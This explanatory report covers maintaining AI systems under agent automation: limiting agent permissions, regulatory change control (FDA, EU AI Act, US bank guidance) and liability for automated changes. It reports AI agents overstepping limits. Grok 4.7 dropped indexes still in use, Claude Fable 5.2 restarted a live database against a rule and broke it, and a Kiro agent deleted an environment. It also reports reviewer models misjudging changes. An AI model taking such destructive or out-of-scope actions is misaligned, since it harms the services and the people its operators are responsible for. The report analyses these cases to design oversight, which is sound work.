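*Incident-Arena* sets 20 repair tasks on live applications and gives the agent limited permissions. Ordinary software, not a language model, checks each repair while traffic continues or after the affected service restarts. A repair that goes beyond its permitted scope fails, even if the service works again. If the only requirement were that every service be running afterwards, deleting and recreating an environment could count as a success.

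PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) gave leading models maintenance tasks on live databases running Postgres, a widely used database program, while other programs were reading and writing data. Each database had a primary server, which accepts changes, and a second server that copies it. Acting alone, the models caused 13 measured harms.

Most current models can write a valid database command, but whether it is safe depends on what else is happening in the system. Grok 4.7, for example, deleted indexes, the lookup structures that speed up searches, because the primary server was not using them. The second server was still using them, and its searches became extremely slow. A command that changes a table's structure may have to wait for a slow report to finish, and every new request for that table then waits behind the command. Deleting a table takes milliseconds on a test copy with 128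 rows, but deleting a five-terabyte table can delay copying data to the second server.

Claude Fable 5.2 tied for the best result overall, but in all five attempts at one task it violated an unstated rule against restarting the database. Three attempts broke the live primary server. The other two stopped during a rehearsal, but only because a limit the model had set happened to trip.

PostgresAI proposes an arrangement in which one model investigates and drafts a change but cannot write to the database. Rule-based software tests the change on a copy of the database, and a second model reviews the results. Only the rule-based software can apply the approved steps. When PostgresAI replayed the models' changes, this arrangement blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes and approved 377 of the 378 others.

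These figures are encouraging but weak evidence. With only 13 harms, the 95% interval for the share blocked runs from about 64% to nearly 100%. PostgresAI, which sells database tools, ran the replay on cases it had already studied. The results also depend heavily on the choice of reviewer. GLM-5.3 approved a dangerous change because the change had run quickly on a small table, and Claude Haiku 5.5 blocked almost everything.

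### Limiting the damage from one change

Since neither agents nor reviewers reliably recognise a harmful change, an organisation also has to limit what such a change can do. The simplest way is to give the agent its own account instead of an engineer's. Its permissions should be the overlap between what the engineer may do and what the task requires:

agent's permissions = engineer's permissions ∩ task's permissions

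Suppose an engineer at the bank has permission to read payments, start training jobs, release models and delete stored data. An agent retraining the fraud model needs only the first two permissions, so it gets those and loses them when the job ends. Under a rule like this, Kiro could have deleted the environment only if someone had decided beforehand that its task required deletion.

Narrow permissions can prevent repairs, because an agent that isn't allowed to restart a server can't fix a fault that needs a restart. They also don't stop an agent from using a permitted action harmfully. An agent that tunes a database needs permission to remove indexes, and Grok 4.7 removed the wrong ones.

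Making actions reversible helps with such mistakes. An agent could build the new environment first, move users to it, and keep the old one for a week before deleting it. If the new environment fails, an engineer can send users back within minutes, whereas if the agent deletes the old one first, the service stays down until the rebuild is finished. The extra week of servers usually costs little compared with an outage.

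Deletions and other irreversible steps should need a second person's approval. Amazon's new peer review for production access applies this rule more broadly. Requiring approval only for these steps keeps requests rare, which reduces approval fatigue. The approver should see exactly what the agent will delete and how many customers depend on it. The release software also has to enforce the rule, since a change that bypassed the approval process reportedly caused Amazon's largest retail outage.

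The last control limits how many users a change can reach at first, as a canary release does. The harm from a bad change grows roughly with the number of people affected and the time it takes to reverse the change. On March 5, Amazon lost about a million orders an hour, or 6.3 million in total. If the change had reached only 5% of shoppers and an engineer had reversed it after one hour, Amazon would have lost about 50,000 orders, assuming losses were proportional to the number of shoppers affected.

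A limit of this kind has to cover every change that can affect users, including changes that seem unrelated to the model. Anthropic's routing fault affected less than 1% of requests for more than three weeks, until a load-balancing change increased that share by a factor of up to 20. If the bank's release software limits new fraud models to 5% of payments but lets anyone redirect the remaining payments in one step, the limit gives little protection.

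Overlapping changes also need a limit, because they make faults harder to trace. Leaving a few days between releases would help engineers trace a complaint to its cause, but there isn't time for that when an agent produces a hundred changes a week. The bank could instead give each change to a separate group of customers and compare each group with one that receives none. The changes would still need to be tested together before full release, because changes that are harmless alone may do damage in combination, as happened with GPT-4o.

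## What regulators require when a system keeps changing

The limits described so far are set by organisations for themselves. Regulators also set limits, but maintenance complicates their work because an approval traditionally covers only the version of a product that was tested. Google's average pipeline updated its models seven times a day, so an approved version would be replaced within hours. Requiring a new approval for every update would lead companies to leave models unchanged while their data drifted, but if updates never needed approval, the model in use might soon have little in common with the approved one.

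Regulators mostly want likely changes to a system assessed in advance, along with its first version, but they differ on who should do the assessing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) itself reviews a manufacturer's plan for future changes. Under the EU's AI Act, most providers will assess their own plans, and US bank regulators leave the method largely to each bank.

### An approved plan for changing a medical device

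In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs the FDA's authorisation to sell diagnostic software, and needs it again for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, federal law has let the FDA authorise changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application and, once the FDA has authorised both, can make the planned changes without applying again. The FDA's current advice for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), replaces a version from December 2024.

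Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* summarises the three parts of a plan: the planned modifications; the method for developing, validating and implementing them; and an assessment of their impact. The FDA expects the modifications to be few and specific enough to test. It also asks the manufacturer to state whether people or software will implement each one, so a plan can include fully automated updates if the FDA accepts the safeguards.

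For example, suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs in adults' chest X-rays and moves suspicious images to the top of the radiologist's queue. It expects hospitals to buy new brands of scanner, whose images may confuse the model. Its plan might contain the following:

- Planned change: retrain the model on adult X-rays from additional scanners, keeping the same architecture and the same use.
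- Method: have three radiologists label the new images, then test the candidate on 2,000 images that the developers have never seen, 400 of which show a collapsed lung. The lower end of the 95% interval for sensitivity, the share of collapsed lungs found, must be above 90%. False alarms may not increase by more than one percentage point on any brand of scanner. An engineer releases the update after checking the results.
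- Impact assessment: the model may improve on new scanners and get worse on old ones, which is why the tests report each brand separately.

A retrained candidate finds 376 of the 400 collapsed lungs, or 94%. The lower end of its confidence interval is about 91%, so if it also passes the test for false alarms, the company can release it without a new submission. If a candidate finds only 368, or 92%, the lower end is about 89%, and the company cannot release it.

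Suppose the engineers notice that the model has also learned to recognise broken ribs, and they want to add an alert for them. The company would need a new submission, however accurate the alert is, because the alert is outside the plan and gives the device a new use. The company would also need a new submission to lower the limit from 90% to 88% so that the second candidate could pass, because that would change the plan itself. The FDA's guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a modification still needs a submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

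The method must also guard against lucky results. If the company trained 20 candidates whose true sensitivity was exactly 90%, each would have about a 2.5% chance of passing the sensitivity test, and the chance that at least one passed could approach 40%. A careful plan therefore limits the number of attempts or requires new test images after a few.

Plans of this kind suit retraining pipelines better than AI agents, because a pipeline repeats a known procedure that the manufacturer can describe years ahead. YouTube's agents wrote changes to the architecture and the reward that nobody had listed, and a manufacturer could hardly assess the impact of such changes in advance. The manufacturer could still let an agent search for better ways to carry out a planned change, as long as every candidate stays within the plan's description of that change and passes the authorised tests.

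A plan for changing a device is also different from a plan for monitoring it. The FDA's tests may show that an update was safe when it was released, but someone still has to notice when the device needs another one. Few of the AI-based tools in the review cited by Dolin and colleagues had a plan for doing so.

### The EU's high-risk rules and when they start

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places most of its maintenance duties on the providers and deployers of high-risk systems. Some of these systems are products that already need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices, or safety components of such products. Others serve purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, education, law enforcement and assessing people's creditworthiness. A model that scores loan applicants is therefore normally high-risk, but a bank's fraud model is not high-risk on that ground, because the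 creditworthiness category excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

The high-risk requirements were due to apply to the purposes listed in Annex III from August 2, 2026, and to regulated products and their safety components from August 2, 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. The amendments entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. As of December 2026, providers and deployers are preparing for these requirements but do not yet have to meet them.

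The Act applies to high-risk systems released before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly after it. If the systems are intended for use by public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not the design changes. A private bank that starts using a credit model in November 2027 could therefore keep it outside these rules for years if the model's design changed little. Under Recital 177 of the original Act, a significant change here is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, a term discussed below. Planned routine retraining would therefore probably not bring the model under the rules.

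Because of this transition, companies don't have to reassess all their old systems at once. But it also gives the bank a reason to leave a mediocre model alone, because a thorough redesign would bring duties that don't apply to the existing version.

### When an update counts as a substantial modification

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, contains the definition that matters most for maintenance, that of a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose.

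After such a change the system needs a new conformity assessment, even if the same deployer simply goes on using it, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. For systems that continue to learn after release, the article exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation. (The Commission's online copy of this article does not yet include the 2026 amendments, so a provider should check the wording in the Official Journal.)

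Suppose the bank plans to retrain its credit model every month on the latest three years of loans. Its first assessment records the method, a minimum accuracy and a maximum gap of four percentage points between the model's error rates for men and women. The gap starts at two points. If each retraining adds half a point, every update looks minor, but the fifth takes the gap to 4.5 points, outside what the bank assessed. The bank therefore has to test each new model against the recorded limits as well as against the previous one.

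*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the regulation think tank CERRE, notes that how broadly to write the plan is a strategic choice. A broad plan lets the provider make more updates without a new assessment, but one that is too broad ("any change that improves accuracy") leaves almost nothing to check an update against. CERRE's members include Apple and Microsoft, and both contributed to the series in which the paper appeared.

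The FDA can refuse a plan like that. Under the AI Act, most providers of systems listed in Annex III will judge their own plans, because Article 43 gives them an internal procedure that involves no outside body. Biometric systems are the exception, and their providers sometimes need an outside assessor. An authority may later disagree with a provider's judgement, but by then the system may have been updated hundreds of times.

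The definition leaves it uncertain whether many ordinary updates count as substantial modifications. CERRE gives the example of a hiring tool that its vendor assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs in shops. If the employer also uses it to choose staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds an analysis of video recordings, the modification is probably substantial. It is less clear whether it is substantial if the employer uses the tool for all its vacancies, retrains it on the past year's applications or lowers the score needed for the shortlist. Lowering the score changes no code or training data, but it can change who gets an interview. It is also unclear how to treat a vendor's update that replaces the underlying language model.

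CERRE suggests that regulators publish criteria for substantial modification, with lists of changes that do and do not count. It includes new arrangements for human oversight among the changes that may count. If the bank told its assessor that an engineer approves every update, and later lets software release updates on its own, the new release process could itself be a substantial modification. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on the subject.

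CERRE points to the EU's general guide to product rules, under which a manufacturer reassessing a modified product doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect. The bank therefore has a reason to keep good change records, since it can reuse old evidence only if it can show which parts of the system have stayed the same.

### Updates that affect other systems or other purposes

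An update can comply with its own plan and still cause problems elsewhere. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to raise an alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. The second system uses the risk estimate to set stricter alarm limits for high-risk patients.

Suppose the second system treats anyone with an estimated risk above 20% as high-risk. The vendor of the first system then releases a planned update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. A patient whose estimated risk was 24% now gets an estimate of 18%, and therefore looser alarm limits. The new estimate may be right, but the hospital validated those limits using the old estimates. Neither system has had a substantial modification on its own, although the combination has changed. The hospital would need advance notice from the vendor and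 a test of both systems together, but the definition of a substantial modification does not by itself guarantee either.

Changing a system's purpose can have legal effects even if its model stays the same. The bank's customer-service chatbot is not high-risk while it explains opening hours and card fees. If an employee instructs it to judge whether a customer qualifies for a loan, it may take on a purpose listed in Annex III. The bank, which had only been using somebody else's model, could then become the provider of a high-risk system. CERRE describes the same result for a company that builds a tool for filtering job applicants on top of a general language model. An organisation that makes a substantial modification to another provider's high-risk system also becomes its provider.

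With an agent, it may be hard to say who changed the purpose. CERRE considers the rule badly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour rather than from the operator's deliberate choice. The safest course for the bank is probably to prevent the agent from editing the chatbot's list of permitted tasks and require a person to approve every change to it.

The Act exempts research and testing before a system's release, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE notes that companies often send a random group of users to an unreleased version, much as in the canary releases described earlier. A strict reading of the Act could make every such test costly, but a lenient one could let companies avoid the rules by calling a release a test. For high-risk systems, the Act allows real-world tests under specific conditions. A shadow test probably raises fewer problems than a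 canary release, because the candidate's answers don't affect anyone.

### Oversight, monitoring and incident reports

The Act's rule on human oversight concerns the use of a system more than its maintenance. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely.

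Article 14 does not require a person to approve each update, so it allows people to work on the loop. But an update can undermine their oversight. Suppose the credit model's scores used to run from 0 to 100, and a new version is much less likely to give scores above 80. A loan officer who has learned to trust anything above 80 will misread the output until somebody explains the change. An update that changes what the output means should therefore come with new instructions for the people who rely on it. Those instructions may not be enough for people to catch the model's mistakes, given the discouraging results of the experiments described earlier.

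The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend its use.

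Six months can be too short for a credit model, because loans may take longer to default. Financial institutions keep such logs under their own sector's rules, and they can meet the Act's general monitoring duty by complying with financial law on internal governance. It would still be useful for the bank to keep its change records for as long as the loans last.

The provider has to monitor the system across all its customers. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires a documented plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including, where relevant, its interaction with other AI systems. Analysing these interactions could help the hospital in CERRE's example if the two vendors share enough information. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for these plans, which leaves providers three months before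 the first application date. A bank that builds a credit model for its own use is both provider and deployer, so it has both sets of duties.

Providers must also report serious incidents. These include death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets the deadlines, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

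| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

A provider can send an incomplete report first and the rest later. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the reporting duty starts on the same two dates, in December 2027 and August 2028.

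Ordinary maintenance faults can become reportable. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the Commission's draft guidance counts misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and downtime as possible incidents or malfunctions, but they are serious only if they lead to one of the listed harms. For example, if a faulty update makes the credit model reject more applicants from one ethnic group, the bank may have broken anti-discrimination law and have to report it, even if it rolls back the update the next morning.

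An automated loop can also destroy evidence of what caused an incident. After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it. Under Article 73, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system during the investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. A pipeline that releases seven versions a day would produce 105 in the 15 days allowed for a report. If it kept only the latest model and data, investigators could not reconstruct the version that did the harm.

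The bank should therefore save the faulty version, its data and its logs before software rolls back or retrains the system. Copying these files takes little time, so the rollback can still happen within minutes. The software also needs to alert a person whenever it makes an emergency change, because its error-rate limits don't show whether a customer has been seriously harmed.

### What US bank regulators expect

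US banks had guidance on maintaining models long before the recent AI boom. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7. The agencies asked banks to validate their models, monitor them in use, have independent experts challenge them, and review every model at least once a year.

On April 17, 2026, the same two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. They also withdrew several related documents, including a 2021 statement on models that help banks detect money laundering, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance keeps the main ideas of the 2011 version, but it sets no fixed interval for checks, and their timing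 and depth now depend on the risk of each model.

Validation checks whether a model performs as expected and what its limitations are. For the bank's fraud model, a validator would start with the design and might ask why the model uses account age and whether the training data include enough foreign payments. Next, outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with the frauds the bank later confirmed. Ongoing monitoring then checks whether changes in products, customers or market conditions have made the model less reliable. If performance falls outside the limits the bank has set, the Federal Reserve suggests adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model.

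The most demanding idea is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people who can get a model changed. These people need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to have an effect. A junior engineer who approves an agent's updates may understand them perfectly but lack the standing to halt a release that the head of payments wants. A second language model may have the expertise, but it has no standing unless the bank gives its objections some force, for example by letting it block a release until a person has replied.

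SR 26-2 lets the timing of validation depend on the frequency and scope of changes, among other things, but does not specify when a retrained model needs a new one. The bank could reasonably validate the whole retraining pipeline thoroughly, including its data checks and gates, and then rely on automatic tests and outcomes analysis while the training recipe stays the same. A new input, architecture or objective would call for another validation. An agent that changes the recipe every day would quickly use up the validators' time, so the bank might let it search for improvements continuously but release them only once a quarter.

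A bank normally validates a model before first using it, but the agencies accept that it may use the model first if the business need is urgent. The bank should then tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and add controls. For instance, if criminals have found a new method of fraud, the bank could apply an unvalidated candidate model only to payments above $1,000 and have analysts check a daily sample of the payments it blocks.

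The Federal Reserve considers it sound practice for a bank to understand the design and performance of any model it buys and to monitor the model's results, even when the supplier keeps its code and data secret. Since a supplier can change its model without warning, monitoring the results is likely to be more dependable than relying on the bank's understanding of the model.

All this is advice, and the agencies state that failing to follow it will not in itself lead to supervisory criticism. They can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. They expect the advice to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. This flexibility spares small banks from writing long reports on minor models, but it also makes it easier for large banks to cut back on independent review when money is short.

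A footnote in SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to decide on suitable controls. If an agent maintains a bank's fraud model, the guidance covers each model that the agent produces but not the agent itself. A validator could therefore examine one of these models in detail without asking what permissions the agent had or how many failed attempts it made. A July note from the consultancy CRA, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), mentions that the agencies plan to ask for information on generative and agentic AI, which would be an early step towards guidance on them.

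### The three approaches compared

| | FDA change control plan | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | US bank guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may change the system | The manufacturer, within the plan that the FDA authorised | The provider, within its assessed plan; anyone else who substantially modifies the system becomes its provider | The bank, under its own policy |
| What evidence is required | Results of the tests in the plan, meeting its limits | Technical documentation and monitoring data; a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification | Validation and monitoring in proportion to the model's risk (recommended) |
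| Who must be told | The FDA, through a new submission, before a change outside the plan | The authorities, about serious incidents; the provider, if a deployer finds a risk or a serious incident | Nobody outside the bank; people inside it should know the model's limits |
| Position in December 2026 | In use | High-risk requirements start in December 2027 and August 2028 | In use, but not enforceable |

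The FDA's approach gives the strongest assurance for a single update because an outsider examines the limits before anyone has a candidate update to defend. But if a device needs a repair that the plan didn't cover, the manufacturer may have to wait for a new authorisation, whereas the bank can release an unvalidated fraud model the same afternoon. Whether the assurance is worth the delay depends on the system. Delaying an improvement to a lung detector by some months may do less harm than one bad update, but a fraud model that nobody can change for months would be close to useless.

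None of the three requires a person to approve every change, and each allows some automated maintenance. They call for someone to define the acceptable changes beforehand and keep evidence that later changes stayed within that definition. Software can enforce these limits well, but it is much less able to recognise that a change has altered a system's purpose, because that depends on how people use the system.

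## Who is accountable when an automated change causes harm

A change can stay within every limit set by a regulator or company and still hurt somebody. Suppose an agent retrains a bank's fraud model, and the new version passes every check but blocks a customer's rent payment. The customer may want to know who made the change, who could have stopped it, who can explain why it happened and who will pay the late fee. These can be four different people or organisations, although the bank may call all of them "accountable".

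### Four meanings of accountability

The table compares a model that an engineer retrains by hand with one that an agent maintains.

| Meaning | Engineer retrains the model | Agent retrains the model |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | The engineer | The agent |
| Having authority to stop it | The engineer or the head of payments | The head of payments, if somebody can still halt a release |
| Explaining what happened | The engineer, from notes and memory | Whoever can read the agent's logs, perhaps only its vendor |
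| Paying for harm | The bank | The bank, which may recover some of the money from the vendor |

Handing the work to an agent directly changes only the first row, but decisions that look purely technical can change the others. If releases stop waiting for approval, the engineer may no longer be able to stop one in time. If the vendor stores the agent's logs on its own servers, the bank may be unable to explain its own model. The duty to pay stays with people and companies, because an agent has no money and nobody can sue it.

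An approver's name in the change record shows who had formal authority over the change, but not whether that person understood it or had time to read it. Two well-known arguments about blame start from that difference.

### When nobody had enough control

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. On this view, people are responsible for an outcome only if they controlled it, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. The maker of an ordinary machine has this control through the design, and the operator has it by following the manual. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own rules, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do. It would therefore be unfair to blame either of them and pointless to blame the machine. Matthias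 thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or deal with harm for which nobody is responsible.

A maintenance agent seems to make the problem worse because the engineers who set it up can't foresee the architectural changes it will generate next month.

Critics reply that somebody still chose to use the machine. A driver with a fogged windscreen can choose not to drive, even if they can't control what the car hits. Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), argued that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on how people assign responsibility, and that nothing in the technology makes one inevitable. Daniel Tigard went further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that responsibility involves more than deserving blame, and that we can still demand explanations and better conduct. Santoni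 de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), separated several problems that Matthias had treated as one. When a public body can't explain a decision, for example, the remedy is different from when a victim can find nobody to blame.

The comparison with a fogged windscreen works well for careless releases but less well for careful ones. If the bank tested the new model thoroughly, released it slowly and watched it closely, and a rare combination of inputs still harmed somebody, perhaps nobody did anything wrong. The same is true when a well-made brake fails. Learning machines probably make blameless harm more common, which is a weaker conclusion than Matthias's.

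### When the nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how a person with little control over an automated system can take the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. Accounts of the accident nevertheless stressed the operators' errors.

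Both arguments apply to an engineer who approves 400 of an agent's changes in an eight-hour day, an average of 72 seconds per change without breaks. Suppose one of those changes makes the fraud model treat missing account ages as zero, and the bank wrongly freezes hundreds of accounts.

By Matthias's standard, the reviewer and the engineers who built the agent knew too little to be responsible. But the manager who set the workload could have done the same calculation. This supports Johnson's reply, since the manager controlled the one decision that made careful review impossible.

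If Elish is right, an investigation will probably start with the reviewer, because the change record names them, and the bank can truthfully announce that a person approved the change. Amazon attributed its Cost Explorer outage to user error, which may be a real example of this, though the published accounts don't establish how much control the engineer had.

The idea of a crumple zone shouldn't excuse everyone who works near a machine. If the release tool had shown a warning about missing ages and the reviewer had dismissed it, the reviewer would deserve some of the blame. An investigator would need to find out how long the reviewer had, whether the screen showed anything that would have revealed the fault, and what happened to reviewers who said no. Missing a fault is weak evidence of carelessness by itself, because people missed so many faults in the experiments described earlier.

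### Paying without blame: the EU's new product liability rules

In the EU, manufacturers already owe compensation for harm caused by defective products, even if nobody was careless, and *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly extends this liability to software. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. The 1985 rules still cover older products.

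The Directive takes effect through national laws, and some countries are late. An August 2026 update to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reported that only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted theirs, while eight others had published bills. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

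Under the Directive, software is a product whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. The provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer, and so does a company that develops a product for its own use. Software is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider any ability the software has to keep learning after release. The preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour. The manufacturer therefore can't avoid liability by citing the unpredictability on which Matthias bases his argument.

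The rules cover only certain kinds of harm to individuals:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except property used only for professional purposes and the defective product itself;
- loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

Financial loss alone doesn't qualify, nor does discrimination or a breach of privacy. The customer with the blocked rent payment would have to rely on the contract with the bank or on national negligence law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise reports that JPMorgan leaves the client to bear losses caused by its AI agent.

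Politicians disagree about whether the EU should fill such gaps. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in a parliamentary debate in October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Kokalari's argument is stronger for preventing harm than for compensating victims, since the AI Act mainly sets duties for companies and doesn't create a general right to damages.

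Harm during testing is another gap, because a manufacturer isn't liable under the Directive if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with AI agents have drawn attention to harm before release, and that the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability act that covers it.

### Updates and modifications

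A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The European Union has largely removed this defence for software. It fails if the defect comes from an update, a missing update that was necessary for safety, or a substantial modification, as long as the cause was within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can send updates has this control even if it doesn't send them.

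Suppose a company's agent updates the software in a home heating controller overnight, and the new version overheats a boiler and damages the house. The company can't defend itself by showing that the controller worked perfectly when the owner bought it.

The Directive's rule on missing updates could matter for drift. It doesn't oblige anyone to release updates, but a manufacturer may be liable if a product becomes unsafe without one. The preamble discusses security vulnerabilities, while the article refers more broadly to updates "necessary to maintain safety", so it is uncertain whether a court would apply the rule to a medical model that nobody has retrained for five years. A company therefore can't assume that leaving its model alone will protect it from liability.

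Releasing a better version of a system doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective. If a customer negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the harm, a court can reduce or refuse compensation.

A substantially modified product is legally a new product. Product safety law defines which modifications are substantial. If it sets no threshold, a change is substantial when it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment didn't foresee, and also changes the hazard or raises the risk. Both updates and a model's continuous learning can modify a product.

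The manufacturer remains responsible for modifications it makes or authorises. Anyone else who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it or puts it into service becomes its manufacturer, though ordinary repairs don't have this effect. A hospital that retrains a purchased diagnostic model without the original manufacturer's consent could therefore be liable as its manufacturer, unless it proves that the harm came from a part it hadn't affected.

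Modifications also affect how long a company can face claims. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after a product goes on the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. Substantial modifications restart the period, but routine updates don't. If a company releases a system in March 2027 and substantially modifies it in May 2031, the ten-year period for the modified product runs until May 2041.

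One remaining defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, and it can cover the whole period in which the product was under the manufacturer's control, so a company that updates a model for six years can't rely on what researchers knew in the first year. Countries can also abolish this defence within limits, and Finland's draft law leaves it out, according to Freeman and colleagues.

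### Who has to prove what

The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. An outsider could find this almost impossible for an AI system, so the European Union has made it easier to get evidence. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as necessary and proportionate. The preamble extends this to new documents the defendant must compile from existing material, such as a readable history of one model's changes.

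A court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the claimant still faces excessive technical difficulty in proving a defect or its link to the damage despite the disclosure, the court must presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

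Poor records can hurt a company's defense. The duty to disclose covers only evidence the defendant has, so it doesn't extend to logs that never existed. But missing records make it harder for the claimant to prove the case, which makes it easier to qualify for the lower standard of proof, and they leave the company with little evidence for a rebuttal. The court can also presume a defect if the law required the product to keep logs and it was unable to.

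### Blaming the AI in California

Since January 1, 2026, a narrower California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Its definition of AI, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs, which is broad enough to include both a fraud model and the agent that maintains it.

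The plaintiff still needs a ground for the claim, so the law does not make companies liable for everything their AI does. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* sets out one such ground, the state's existing rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Labour unions supported the bill, and the industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. Amendments in September 2025 clarified which arguments remain. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* shows that defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

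If the bank's agent raised the threshold for blocking payments and a customer sued, the bank could not legally defend itself by arguing that the agent had acted on its own. It could still argue that the change didn't cause the loss, that the vendor was mostly at fault, or that no reasonable bank would have foreseen such a change. The last argument is close to the forbidden one, so courts will have to decide how to tell them apart.

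In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy predicts that jurors may see unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of weak safeguards, and advises companies to document their risk controls. This is a commentator's prediction, not a finding from trials under AB 316.

### Courts and chatbots

A small Canadian case shows what can happen when a company tries to deny responsibility for its own software. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling, but linked to a page stating that they could not apply after travelling. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt went to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal.

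In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the website, and that customers had no reason to think one page was more trustworthy than another.

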